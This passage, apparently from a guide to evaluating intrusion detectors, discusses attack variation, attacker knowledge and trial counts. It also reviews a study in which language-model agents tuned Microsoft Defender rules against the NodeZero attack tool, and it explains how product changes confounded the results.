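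Testers can produce a wider range of attacks by varying the conditions under which they generate them. Flood and colleagues ran a flood attack with 60 combinations of network speed and web page size, whereas CICIDS2017 has only one. Testers can then train a model on some runs and test it on others to see whether it has learned more than the details of one run.

Researchers disagree about how much the test attacker should know. Arp and colleagues prefer white-box attackers where possible, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Apruzzese and colleagues object that few intruders know this much. Testers can simulate attackers with and without this knowledge and report the difference in results, which shows how much the defence depends on secrecy. In the running example, keeping the threshold secret delayed a cautious intruder by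 only nine hours.

A failed attack proves little about a detector if the attacker was incompetent, so testers should first show that the same person or program can beat a detector with a known weakness. A vendor testing its own product has little reason to look for a strong opponent, so a test by an outside team would be more convincing.

Live trials also need many attacks. If a detector catches 20 out of 20 independent attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, testers would need to run 299 attacks without a miss. At one to two hours per attack, this would take 12 to 25 days of continuous testing, during which the attacker may learn and the product may change.

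### When the product changes during the test

Prinos and Brush ran into the second of these problems in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (June 2026), which presents a framework for testing AI agents that choose the settings of a commercial EDR product. They work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero, the automated attack tool used in their tests.

The study covered 20 attacks over nine days on a purpose-built company network of eight machines, protected by Microsoft Defender XDR. In each round, NodeZero attacked the network and the framework matched its record of the attack with Defender's. A language model then read the results and chose which protective rules to switch on before the next attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small security model from Cisco took turns in this role over four pairs of trials.

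Defender also has a layer that automatically restricts user accounts, and the agents could not adjust it. On May 18, with none of the agents' rules switched on, this layer blocked 111 actions during an attack. Two days later, with the same settings, it blocked 991, along with some kinds of action it had not blocked before. The researchers had already turned off Microsoft's cloud-based protection to keep such changes out of the results.

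Prinos and Brush say that the product's behaviour changed although neither the team nor the agents changed its settings, but Microsoft may not have updated it. They also report that alerts left over from earlier attacks made Defender rate the machines as riskier and intervene more. They began a full clean-up between attacks only after the first two pairs of trials, and the next two starting attacks produced 2 and 71 blocks. NodeZero also varied its route from one attack to the next. The rise may reflect the earlier testing, a change in the product, a different attack or a combination of these.

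The cause hardly matters for comparing the two agents, because an agent that happened to run on a day when the automatic layer was active would look much better than its rival. Across the 16 attacks after the agents had chosen their rules, those rules accounted for 51 of 4,758 recorded blocks, and the automatic layer accounted for the rest. The starting account also mattered, because the layer restricted essentially one user, whose account NodeZero had entered first, and did not restrict the other users whose accounts NodeZero used.

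Even the number of blocks is a poor measure. One rule, meant to stop attackers stealing passwords from memory, fired 55 times, mostly on ordinary Windows processes and never within a minute of a matching action by NodeZero. But Defender reports such events at most once an hour for each process, so the rule may have stopped attacks that are missing from Defender's log. Prinos and Brush recommend checking the product's record against the attacker's. In their trials, NodeZero recorded 15 actions that Defender had apparently stopped, and two had no matching entry in Defender's log.

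The framework covers only part of the fuller test. It puts a real product on a running network, but the defence adapted rather than the attacker. NodeZero used the same template throughout, and the paper does not describe it analysing Defender between attacks to find a way past it. Each trial could take up to four hours, and both main products need paid licences, so few university groups could repeat the work.

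A team that can run only a few live trials could still run the same simple attack, with the same settings, at the start and end of each day. If the product's response changes, the team knows not to attribute the day's other results to whatever the team was testing.
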